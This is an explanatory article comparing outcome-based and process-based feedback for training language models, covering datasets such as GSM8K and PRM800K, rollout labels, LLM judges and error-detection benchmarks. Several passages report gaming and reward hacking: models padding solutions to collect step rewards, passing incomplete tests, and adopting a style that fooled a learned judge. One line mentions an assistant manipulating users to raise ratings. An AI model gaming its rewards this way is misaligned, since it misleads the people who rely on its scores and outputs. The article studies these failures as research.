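# Process-based and outcome-based feedback for training AI, and the shortage of expert process data

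## What is the difference between rewarding outcomes and rewarding steps?

Outcome-based and process-based feedback are two ways of training an AI system to do work that takes several steps. Outcome feedback is a reward or label based only on the final result, such as whether an answer is right or a program passes its tests. Process feedback is a reward or label for each step toward the result. Developers use both, mostly to train language models in mathematics, programming and longer tasks that involve other software. Process feedback is harder to get because somebody has to judge the steps or write out good ones as examples, and experts seldom record how they work.

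### How a language model writes and learns

A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a problem $x$, it picks a first token, then a second in the light of the first, and so on until it stops. The probability of a whole solution of $L$ tokens is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

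The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model's policy, its rule for choosing the next token. Researchers group the tokens into steps. A step is usually a line in school arithmetic, but in a longer task it may be a web search or an edit to a file. The text of the intermediate steps is called the reasoning trace.

Training changes the numbers inside the model so that some texts become more probable and others less. One method is imitation, in which the developer supplies a text and adjusts the model to make that text more likely. In the other, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own complete attempt (a rollout), a person or program scores it, and the adjustment makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score solutions, while imitation needs someone who can write a good one. However, in reinforcement learning the model has to produce a good attempt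 before there is anything to reward.

### Two solutions to one problem

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems with human-written solutions. In one problem, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week. He closes on Monday and Friday. He sells 20 crates over the weekend, 15 on Tuesday, 12 on Wednesday and 18 on Thursday. By how many crates does he miss his target? He sells 65, so the answer is 55.

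In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues print a solution from a model they trained using feedback on whether its final answers were right. The table shows a shortened version beside an invented solution that goes wrong only in its last line. A label of 1 means correct and 0 means incorrect.

| Line | Model's solution | Label | Invented solution | Label |
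|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 − 20 − 15 − 12 − 18 | 1 | 20 + 15 + 12 + 18 = 65 crates sold | 1 |
| 2 | 120 − 55 = 65 | 0 | Sam wanted to sell 120 | 1 |
| 3 | He sold 65, so he missed by 120 − 65 = 55 | 0 | He missed by 120 − 65 | 1 |
| 4 | Answer: 55 | 0 | Answer: 45 | 0 |
| Outcome label for the whole | | 1 | | 0 |

The model's first mistake is in line 2, where it adds the four sales figures and gets 55 instead of 65. Subtracting 55 from 120 leaves 65, which by the model's count is the number of crates Sam did not sell. In line 3 the model makes a second mistake by treating 65 as the number he sold. It subtracts 65 from 120 and gets 55, the correct answer. Outcome feedback therefore gives this solution full marks, but it gives the invented solution none, even though a teacher would mark that solution's first three lines correct.

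Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to find the first major mistake, then mark everything before it as correct and everything from there on as incorrect. The line-by-line labels follow this rule, so line 4 of the model's solution gets a 0 even though 55 is the right number. The labels apply to what the model wrote, which Uesato and colleagues caution may not match the computation inside the network.

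*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three models of seven or eight billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50 to 69 per cent of the correct answers came with reasoning that fell below the paper's threshold for soundness. This suggests that cases like Sam's crates aren't rare, at least in small models. The figure doesn't carry over to the strongest systems, because the models tested were small and the result depends on where one sets the threshold.

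Still, a model that confuses crates sold with crates unsold will get most such problems wrong, so over thousands of problems outcome feedback will discourage the mistake. Uesato and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics, where bad steps usually lead to wrong answers. They expect outcome feedback to be less effective at discouraging bad steps in other fields. For instance, an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might raise its ratings by manipulating the user.

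### Scoring steps and showing steps

A developer can train a model by scoring what it did, which is feedback, or by giving it something to copy, which is a demonstration. Feedback and demonstrations can each concern either the outcome or the process.

The best-known example of process feedback is PRM800K, a dataset from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People marked each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing a training set of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The GSM8K dataset contains process demonstrations, which are records of people's steps that a model learns to imitate. Cobbe and colleagues told their problem writers to explain their working as fully as they could.

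| | On the outcome | On the process |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback**: a score for what the model did | *Outcome feedback.* A program compares the model's final number with the answer key. | *Process feedback.* A person marks each line of the model's solution, as in PRM800K. |
| **Demonstration**: something to imitate | *Outcome demonstration.* The model trains on questions paired with bare answers. | *Process demonstration.* The model trains on a person's worked solution, as in GSM8K. |

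The outcome demonstration is the least useful of the four for work of this kind. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model to give only the answer, it solved 5.2 per cent of the test problems, against 20.6 per cent when it trained on full solutions. The comparison changes both the training data and whether the model can write out its calculations before answering.

Both entries in the right-hand column produce process data, meaning any record of how work was done, including its reasons, checks and abandoned attempts. A demonstration can include a step the model would never have tried, while step labels can only sort what the model already produces. But labelling steps is easier to organise than collecting demonstrations. Uesato and colleagues at first asked annotators to find each mistaken step and write a corrected version. The researchers had trouble explaining precisely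 what they wanted, and some corrections followed the reference solution even where the model had taken a different, valid route.

### One number or many

Suppose a solution has $T$ steps, $s_1$ to $s_T$. Outcome feedback produces one number, $R$, after the last step. Process feedback produces a number for each step, $r_1$ to $r_T$. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, put the two in a common form by treating the outcome reward as zero everywhere except at the end:

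$$\text{outcome:}\quad r_1 = \dots = r_{T-1} = 0, \quad r_T = R$$

$$\text{process:}\quad r_t = r(x, s_1, \dots, s_t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

A process reward in this form depends only on the problem and the steps so far.

To see what the difference does in training, take the simplest update rule in reinforcement learning, REINFORCE, as the textbook author Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states it for a single final reward:

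$$\nabla J \approx (R - b) \sum_{i=1}^{L} \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

$J$ is the expected reward, and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward over several attempts at the same problem. The factor $R - b$ is the same for every token in a solution. If half of a model's attempts at Sam's problem succeed, $b$ is 0.5, so the factor is +0.5 for every line of the model's solution above, including both mistakes, and −0.5 for every line of the invented solution. With step rewards, the factor for each step is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Using the labels in the table and no baseline, the factors are 1, 0, 0 and 0 for the four lines of the model's solution, and 3, 2, 1 and 0 for those of the invented solution.

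Credit assignment means working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result, and it gets harder as solutions get longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem, Zhang (2026) puts a school arithmetic solution at around 500 tokens and a hard competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. Agents, which use tools over many turns, often exceed 100,000. One wrong tool call at the third turn can make the whole task fail, and a single final reward then penalises dozens of good actions that came after it. Zhang describes giving every token the same credit as crude but says it works for shorter solutions.

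Lightman and colleagues describe the same difficulty in terms of labels. Most attempts at hard problems contain an error somewhere, so labeling another attempt a failure provides little information. Marking where the first error occurs provides more. For a ten-line solution, an outcome label has two possible values, while a label for the first mistake has eleven, one for each line and one for no mistake.

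In practice, a second model often supplies the scores. An outcome reward model predicts whether a whole solution is right, while a process reward model scores each step, typically with a number between 0 and 1 (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Process Reward Models*). The two are easy to confuse because an outcome reward model may also give a running score. The one that Cobbe and colleagues built makes a prediction after every token, but its training labels came only from the final answer, so it learned from outcome feedback.

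### What can go wrong with a reward

The step rewards in the Sam example add up, so a solution padded with true but unnecessary lines would earn more than a short one. This is a simple case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward while failing at what the reward was meant to measure.

Outcome rewards can fail in the same way. Bista notes that a model rewarded for writing code that passes tests can pass incomplete tests without solving the problem. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as hard to hack if the checker is trustworthy, and process reward models as easier to hack because they are trained models that make errors. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) reports a possible example of a process reward being hacked. A model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge of its reasoning adopted an informal, thinking-out-loud style. The paper's explanation, which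 is plausible but a guess, is that the judge may have rewarded the appearance of careful thought rather than the truth of the claims.

The contrast in *VeriGate* is really between a learned scorer and a reliable check, and a learned scorer can be fooled even when it scores outcomes. Cobbe and colleagues used their outcome reward model for best-of-$n$ selection, in which they sampled $n$ solutions and kept the one with the highest score, without changing the model that wrote them. Accuracy rose with the number of samples up to about 400, then began to fall. They attributed the fall to a growing chance of finding a wrong solution that fools the scorer.

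Much depends on whether the task is checkable, meaning that someone can verify its result easily and reliably. A sum with a known answer is checkable, and so is a formal proof that a computer can go through line by line. Lightman and colleagues could label outcomes without human help because their competition problems had answers a program could check. They knew of no simple way to automate the labels for steps, so they hired people to do it. Even a good check can reject a correct answer, and Bista mentions this happening when the model formatted its answer differently from the key.

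Outcomes can also be easier to check than steps. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layout, where engineers can measure power consumption and area, but giving feedback on each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. The reverse is true of summarising a book, because a person has to know the whole book to judge the final summary. An earlier OpenAI project had people supervise summaries of individual sections, which a model then combined and summarised again.

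### Where the terms come from

Researchers faced this choice before language models could do arithmetic. In the mid-2010s they were training neural networks to carry out simple algorithms such as adding and sorting. Neural Turing Machines, from 2014, learned from the final output alone. In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (2015), Reed and de Freitas instead used execution traces, which are complete records of the operations a program performs. To add 96 and 125, their system starts at the right, writes 1, carries 1, moves the pointers left, writes 2, carries 1, and continues until it reaches 221. They argued for using a small number of rich examples rather than a huge number of weak labels, and their system, after training on lists of up to twenty numbers, could sort much longer ones. But somebody had to supply the traces. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search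 and Planning* (2019) replaced them with tests of whether each program had finished correctly, moving from process demonstrations to outcome feedback.

The same choice came up again with language models. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a "verifier", an outcome reward model, on the labels. They acknowledged that some solutions would reach the right answer by flawed reasoning and be labelled correct. By then people were informally discussing the contrast between supervising process and supervising outcomes. Ought, a group working on AI for research, set it out at length in its 2022 essay *The spectrum* and favoured supervising process. Later that year Uesato and colleagues ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a natural language task, and found similar rates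 of wrong answers but a clear difference in the quality of the reasoning. Lightman and colleagues followed in 2023 with harder problems and far more step labels.

### Between the poles

As the title of Ought's essay suggests, the two kinds of feedback are ends of a range. One of its examples is a search engine that judges whether a page is trustworthy by answering smaller questions, such as whether the author is an expert in the field. People designed the process that includes these questions, but the weights that combine the answers could come from users' ratings, which are outcomes.

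The method that produced the flawed solution to Sam's problem mixes the two approaches. Uesato and colleagues had the model write many solutions, kept those with the right answer, and trained the model to imitate them. The model learns from complete reasoning traces, but these are selected only by their final answers, so the training data also includes solutions in which two mistakes cancel out.

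Rubrics can also combine the two kinds of feedback. A rubric is a list of criteria, often written by experts, that a person or model uses to grade an answer. It can award points for the method as well as the result. According to *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), earlier methods that trained on rubrics added the points into one number for the whole attempt. Even though the grader has looked at the steps, the model receives a single reward, so good steps in a failed attempt share its low reward, just as they do under outcome feedback. The paper proposes attaching each rubric item to the step it concerns.

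Xi and colleagues get something close to step-level information from outcome rewards alone. They take a correct worked solution, start the model near the end of it, and reward the model for finishing correctly. Then they move the starting point back towards the beginning. If the model succeeds from line 4 but fails from line 3, the difficulty is probably between those two points. On eight reasoning tasks with a seven-billion-parameter model, the final version of the method, which mixes the starting points, beat ordinary outcome-based reinforcement learning by 4.1 points on average. The method doesn't need step labels, but it does need a correct demonstration to start from.

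## How does a single step get a score?

Step scores come from five main sources: people who mark the steps, trial continuations from each step, calculations that start from outcome labels, language models that act as judges, and programs that check steps exactly. These sources differ in cost, in the mistakes they make, and in what they measure. Depending on the source, a high score can mean that a step is correct, that the model will probably succeed from there, or that the step improved the model's chances of success.

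### People who mark the steps

For the PRM800K dataset, Lightman and colleagues showed labellers a competition problem, its final answer and a solution from a model built on GPT-4. They withheld the answer key's worked solution because it might have biased labellers towards one method. A step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, positive if it also moved the solution forward, and negative otherwise. In Sam's bread problem, repeating that he closes on Monday would be neutral, while adding up his sales would be positive.

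These definitions combine correctness with progress. When Lightman and colleagues turned the labels into scores, however, they counted neutral steps as positive, which gave the best result of the four scoring rules they tried. The resulting score mostly measures correctness. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly notes that labels for process reward models in general concern whether a step is correct, not whether the model is on the right path.

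Labellers worked in two phases. In the first, which produced about 5 per cent of the data, they marked several possible next steps and could write their own if all of them were bad. The steps they wrote were process demonstrations, while the rest of the project collected feedback. But many solutions had long runs of neutral steps that made little progress. In the second phase, labellers marked complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

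The second phase ran for ten rounds. In each round, Lightman and colleagues picked solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, because the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. Then they retrained it on the new labels. From a smaller simulated experiment, they estimated that picking solutions in a similar way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as picking them at random. This selection also skewed the dataset towards wrong answers. Only 14.2 per cent of the solutions reach the correct answer, although 73.1 per cent of the labelled steps are correct.

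Before the second phase, every labeller had to mark 30 test questions and agree with the researchers on at least 75 per cent of them. The researchers kept using hidden test questions throughout and removed labellers whose work got worse. The project collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, and about 800,000 labels remained after the researchers took out test questions and unfinished work. The true error rate of the labels is unknown. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, infer from the 75 per cent threshold that up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong, but the threshold doesn't support that inference because it was the minimum for admission, not the average.

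Experts struggle with this task too. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recruited people with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first error in model-written solutions. The annotators hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators marked each solution, and a fourth and fifth joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30 per cent of the solutions because no three annotators agreed. The first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8 per cent of the flawed solutions kept from the hardest problem set.

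### Finishing the solution many times

Rollout labels replace the human labeller with more attempts by a model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, cut a solution off after a given step, had a model finish it several times, and compared the answers with the key. If $N$ continuations from step $t$ end in the answers $a_1$ to $a_N$, and the correct answer is $a^*$, the soft label is the fraction that match:

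$$q_t = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}$$

The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation is right and 0 if none is.

Suppose six of eight continuations succeed after step 3, but only one of eight succeeds after step 4. The soft label falls from 0.75 to 0.125, so step 4 is suspect. The hard label is 1 for both steps, because a single success is enough.

Eight continuations are a small sample. If the true chance of success is 0.75, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 8}$, or about 0.15. The fall in this example is more than three times the standard error of the difference between the two labels, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A fall from six successes to four would be only about one standard error, which is weak evidence against a step.

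The main cost is computation. Wang and colleagues had a seven-billion-parameter model write eight continuations from each step of about 440,000 solutions. If solutions average six steps, that is around 21 million continuations. The researchers still put the cost well below that of human labelling.

Rollout labels can mark a wrong step as good because the model later recovers, or a correct step as bad because the remaining work is hard. Line 2 of the model's solution to Sam's problem was wrong, yet the solution still reached 55. If one continuation in eight did the same, the hard label would mark line 2 as good. Wang and colleagues checked 160 school arithmetic steps by hand and found that hard labels based on four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter model were right 86 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell with more continuations, which they attributed to bad steps passing because some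 attempt eventually succeeded.

Rollouts are also harder to run for agents. A developer can restart a mathematical solution from its text, but an agent may have edited files or placed an order, and the developer has to restore their state too. Zhang's survey of credit assignment adds that feeding the same text back into a model doesn't restore its internal state exactly, and recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much their results differ.

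### Correctness, value and progress

A soft rollout label estimates the value of a position, meaning the chance of reaching the right answer from there. If $Q_t$ is that chance after step $t$, the progress made by the step is the change:

$$A_t = Q_t - Q_{t-1}$$

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the advantage of the step. In the rollout example, step 4 has a value of 0.125 and an advantage of −0.625. You can't tell from either number whether the step is correct. The invented cases below show how a step can score well on one of the three measures (correctness, value and advantage) and badly on another.

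| Step | Correct? | Chance before | Chance after (value) | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Valid algebra that leads to a much harder equation | Yes | 0.75 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| A slip that the model usually notices and fixes | No | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| An unjustified guess that suggests the right method | No | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.30 |

The slip has the highest value in the table because the model was already close to solving the problem. The guess makes the most progress, although a teacher would mark it wrong.

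Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that process rewards should measure progress, meaning how much a step changes the chance of reaching a correct answer. They say a model sometimes has to write simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer, and that rewarding each step for correctness would discourage this. They also object to using value alone, which is the chance of success after the step. Their example is beam search, in which a program extends several partial solutions and keeps only the most promising. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and another, from a different partial solution, raises it by 0.20. If the chances started at 0.60 and 0.30, they would end at 0.55 and 0.50. Ranking by value would then favor the first step even though it lowered the chance of success, while ranking by progress would favor the second.

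Still, a program with time for only one more attempt should take a 0.55 chance over a 0.50 chance. The argument for rewarding progress is that it keeps promising alternatives available while there is time to explore them. Setlur and colleagues therefore set the effective reward for a step to the model's own value plus a weighted progress term.

A step's progress score depends on which model's chances of success it measures. Setlur and colleagues show that if the progress term uses the model being trained, the update is equivalent to rewarding outcomes alone. The policy gradient already compares each step with the average from the same position, so the extra term adds no information. They therefore use a second model, the prover, to finish the solutions. A very strong prover succeeds whether the step was good or bad, and a very weak one fails either way, so both give progress scores near zero.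 A useful prover succeeds after some of the model's steps and fails after others. It can even be weaker than the model being trained.

### Step scores from outcome labels

Two other methods learn step scores from ordinary outcome labels, without any rollouts from the middle of a solution. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) proposed training a language model so that its own probabilities serve as the reward. PRIME, a reinforcement learning method from 2025, uses the same idea. The reward for token $y_i$ is

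$$r_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the reward model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the reward model as it was before training, and $\beta$ scales the reward. If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.6, the reference model gives it 0.3, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the reward is $0.1 \times \log 2$, or about 0.07. If the two probabilities are swapped, the reward is about −0.07. The score for a step is the sum of the rewards for its tokens.

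The outcome label enters through the total. Since the probability of a solution is the product of its token probabilities, the logarithms add up, and the token rewards sum to $\beta \log [\pi_\phi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ for the whole solution. Training turns this total into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma$ and compares it with the outcome $R$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

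$$\text{loss} = -R \log \sigma\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big) - (1 - R) \log\Big(1 - \sigma\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)\Big)$$

Over many solutions, the reward model raises the probability of tokens that tend to appear in correct ones. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME derives these rewards during training from outcome labels alone and combines them with the outcome reward. It requires outcomes that are either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the approach to agents by training on pairs of attempts, so that the better attempt gets the higher total reward.

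The weakness is that the loss constrains only the total. A total of 2 could come from two steps worth 1 each, or from one step worth 2 and another worth nothing. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between training, which fits complete solutions, and use, which scores partial ones. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found that adding step labels to the training brought no improvement, but it tested the scores through best-of-$n$ selection, where only the final answer counts. The result is therefore weak evidence that the implicit scores already contain the information in step labels.

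Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, make a stronger assumption: a solution is wrong if and only if at least one of its steps is wrong. Their scorer gives a probability $p_t$ that an error has occurred by step $t$. It combines these into a prediction for the whole solution, which training compares with the outcome label:

$$\hat{p} = w_1 p_1 + \dots + w_T p_T, \qquad w_t \text{ proportional to } \exp(p_t / \alpha)$$

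The weights add up to 1. Steps with a higher error probability get more weight, and $\alpha$ controls how much more. For three steps with error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.37. The formula gives 0.52 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.87, close to the maximum, with $\alpha = 0.2$.

Using the maximum itself would match the assumption exactly, but in practice the scorer learned to make a meaningful prediction only at the last step and became an outcome reward model. Spreading some weight over every step prevents this. The assumption is wrong when a model reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, because the label then implies that every step was correct.

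### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that reads a solution and marks its steps, often with written criticism. It needs no rollouts, and it can assess the argument directly instead of inferring its quality from the answer. A judge's usual mistake is to miss errors. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, report that one judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, located the first error in 62.8 per cent of flawed school arithmetic solutions, but in only 36.6 per cent of flawed solutions to olympiad problems from the Omni-MATH collection. It accepted more than 90 per cent of the correct solutions in both sets. Developers can train better judges, but *R-PRM* (2025) describes the shortage of good step-level evaluations for training them as an unsolved problem.

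A judge can also give a probability without any written criticism. In December 2026 Fan, Zheng and colleagues, in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, used a commercial model, Jev 1.13, that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. They gave it the log of an agent's attempt at a household or shopping task and asked, for each step, whether the step had made progress. They then compared each probability $p$ with the average $\mu$ for all steps in a group of attempts at the same task:

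$$c = \frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and the floor of 0.1 stops tiny differences from producing large credits. A step with a score of 0.8 in a group with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2 gets a credit of 2. The scoring cost less than $20 per training run and took under 2 per cent of the training time. It distinguished between steps even in groups where every attempt failed, which outcome feedback can't do because it gives all those attempts the same score.

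In the shopping task, the untrained agent often bought the wrong product, so purchases scored low and searches scored high. Rewarding steps that scored above the average would have taught it to search more and buy less, although it can only succeed by buying something. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases, and searches only with other searches. The judge was also given the attempt's outcome, so its scores spread that outcome over the steps and aren't independent evidence about them.

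### Exact checkers

For some problems, a program can label every step correctly. Pisano and Navigli used planning puzzles written in a formal language that specifies the starting position, possible actions and goal. At each position, their program tried several random actions and classified them. It then took the best action and repeated this until it reached the goal.

| Kind of action | Reward |
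|---|---|
| Impossible in the current position | 0 |
| Leads to a position from which the goal is unreachable | 0.25 |
| Forces the plan to return to an earlier position | 0.5 |
| Valid, but not part of any shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest plan | 1 |

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, pushing a box into the wrong corner gets a score of 0.25 because the player can't pull the box out. The method produced 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems using ordinary processors and no language model.

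The categories are exact, but the scores assigned to them are a choice. A dead end gets 0.25 even though the chance of success from there is zero, so the reward measures neither the chance of success nor simply whether the step is correct. Another limitation is that a template turns each action into a sentence, and the result doesn't read like a model's reasoning. Pisano and Navigli therefore mixed the puzzles with mathematical data instead of relying on puzzles alone.

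Proof assistants such as Lean check mathematical proofs, accepting a step only if it follows from the system's rules. This guarantees that the step is correct, but a correct step may not help complete the proof. The proof also has to be written in the system's formal language before it can be checked.

### Which labels are best at finding mistakes?

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to measure how well a scorer finds errors. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve models to problems that range from school arithmetic to olympiads. For each solution the scorer has to name the first wrong step or declare that there is none. The result is an F1 score, which combines the accuracy $a$ on flawed solutions with the accuracy $b$ on correct ones:

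$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions a scorer accepts and the share of errors it locates, so a scorer that approves everything gets a low F1. One scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels accepted 95.0 per cent of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4.0 per cent of the errors. Its F1 is 7.7, whereas the ordinary average of the two rates would be 49.5.

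Zhang and colleagues trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. They tested each version on ProcessBench and on best-of-8 selection.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts, Zhang and colleagues' data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
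| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels gave the best error detection with the least data. In best-of-8 selection, the larger rollout dataset came first and human labels came third. But the differences in selection were small, and none of the four scorers beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2.

The two tests give different results because a solution can reach the correct answer through bad reasoning, especially on hard problems. Among solutions with correct answers, the ProcessBench annotators found errors in 3.5 per cent for school arithmetic and 51.8 per cent for Omni-MATH. The solutions came from 2024 models, so the rates may be lower now. Best-of-$n$ selection counts only the final answer, so a scorer gains nothing by catching these errors and loses nothing by missing them. This also explains how Wang and colleagues, who measured selection,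 could find that their rollout labels beat PRM800K on competition problems. Their solutions also came from open models and differed from the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K.

ProcessBench favours human labels somewhat, because PRM800K's labellers also worked by finding the first error. On school arithmetic, Zhang and colleagues' rollout labels did better, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2 for the human labels. But on Omni-MATH they scored 19.8 against 44.3, a gap too large for the test's format to explain. The human labels also carried over better to unfamiliar material, even though they covered only the MATH collection of competition problems.

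Combining sources of labels helped. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40 per cent of the data survived, and a scorer trained on it roughly matched one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final seven-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger dataset filtered the same way, reached an F1 of 73.5. Pisano and Navigli's puzzles, which have exact labels, also helped. Adding them to Math-Shepherd's data raised F1 from 30.4 to 44.0, while adding them to PRM800K raised it from 60.6 to 62.9, so they helped more when the existing labels were poor.

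Methods that use only outcome labels have improved but still trail those trained on step labels. With the same base model and the same solutions, Jia and colleagues' method scored 40.2, against 32.5 for implicit rewards and 27.8 for rollout labels. In a separate experiment, it nearly matched a scorer trained on step labels, but the outcome labels came from PRM800K's human annotations, so a solution that reached the right answer by luck didn't count as correct. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also concluded that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors.

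OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model trained to reason at length but not specially trained as a judge, got the best result in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. It scored 87.9, while GPT-4o scored 61.9. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what judges can do now.

### Turning step scores into one number

To compare whole solutions, a developer has to combine their step scores. The product is the natural choice if each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones were. The minimum judges a solution by its weakest step. The sum is standard in reinforcement learning, where the credit for a step includes the rewards that follow it. In this invented example each rule picks a different winner:

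| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | **0.95** | 9.5 |
| B | 0.80, then 0.98 | **0.78** | 0.80 | 1.78 |
| C | Twelve steps at 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.90 | **10.8** |

Multiplying the step scores favours short solutions, and adding them favours long ones. In practice the choice of method may matter little. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2 per cent of problems right with the product and 77.6 per cent with the minimum when they selected among 1,860 solutions to each problem.

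The method of combining step scores matters more with rollout labels, because each score is already a forecast of the final result. If a model has a 0.75 chance of success after each of four steps, the product of the scores is 0.32, even though the forecast never changed. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score alone worked best for scorers trained on rollouts, while the product and the minimum worked better with human or judge labels. But a developer who uses only the last score is in effect using an outcome reward model. Some published process reward models had already shifted towards scoring outcomes. For four of them, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40 per cent of solutions.

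In reinforcement learning, summing step scores also adds up the scorer's errors, and a model can learn to produce steps that get undeservedly high scores. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes a method named PURE that uses the lowest step score instead. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score, and later steps add nothing. Padding a solution with easy steps therefore earns no extra reward.

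### Selecting answers and training models

In best-of-$n$ selection, a scoring mistake can spoil one answer but doesn't change the model that generated it. In reinforcement learning, training makes high-scoring steps more likely, so the model learns to repeat bad steps that were scored too high. Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only for selection and deliberately left reinforcement learning to later work. Their results show that human step labels can produce a good selector, but not that a model would learn well from the same scores.

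Wang and colleagues used their scorer both to choose among a model's answers and to train the model by reinforcement learning. Before the training, the scorer chose a correct answer from 256 attempts on 37.3 per cent of the competition problems, compared with 35.1 per cent for a majority vote. After the training, the scorer fell behind the vote, with 41.1 per cent against 42.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues think the original scorer wasn't good enough to supervise the improved model.

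*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trains the scorer and the model in rounds. In each round, the developer collects rollouts from the current model, trains the scorer on them, and then trains on its scores while keeping the model close to its previous version. If the model changes too much, it takes steps unlike those the scorer learned from, and the scores become less accurate.

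## Does rewarding steps produce better models?

Step rewards often make training faster and sometimes make answers more accurate, but models can also learn to collect the rewards without solving the problem. Some experiments train a model to imitate human solutions, while others use step scores to choose among finished solutions or as rewards in reinforcement learning. A good result in one of these settings doesn't guarantee a good result in another.

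### Answers and reasoning in school arithmetic

In 2022 Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, keeping 1,319 problems for testing. They measured answer error, the share of problems on which the final number is wrong, and reasoning error, the share of solutions with the right final number that contain at least one wrong step. To estimate reasoning error, annotators checked 200 solutions with the right final number from each model.

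The researchers compared four kinds of training:

- Imitation: the model copies GSM8K's human-written solutions.
- Answer checking: the model writes 96 solutions to each problem and trains on ones that reach the right number.
- Outcome reward model: the model writes 96 solutions and trains on the one with the highest score.
- Process reward model: the model writes 96 candidates for each step, continues from the one with the highest score, and trains on the finished solution.

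Every method except imitation ran for up to five rounds. Some runs started from the imitation-trained model. Others started from the base model with five worked examples in its prompt, so they used almost no human reasoning. At test time, each system wrote 96 solutions and chose an answer by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

| Training | Choice of answer | Reasoning error (%) | Answer error (%) |
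|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Majority vote | 11.4 | 22.3 |
| Five examples, then answer checking | Majority vote | 19.8 | 23.5 |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 4.4 | 14.8 |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 3.5 | 14.1 |
| Five examples, then answer checking | Outcome reward model | 12.4 | 16.6 |
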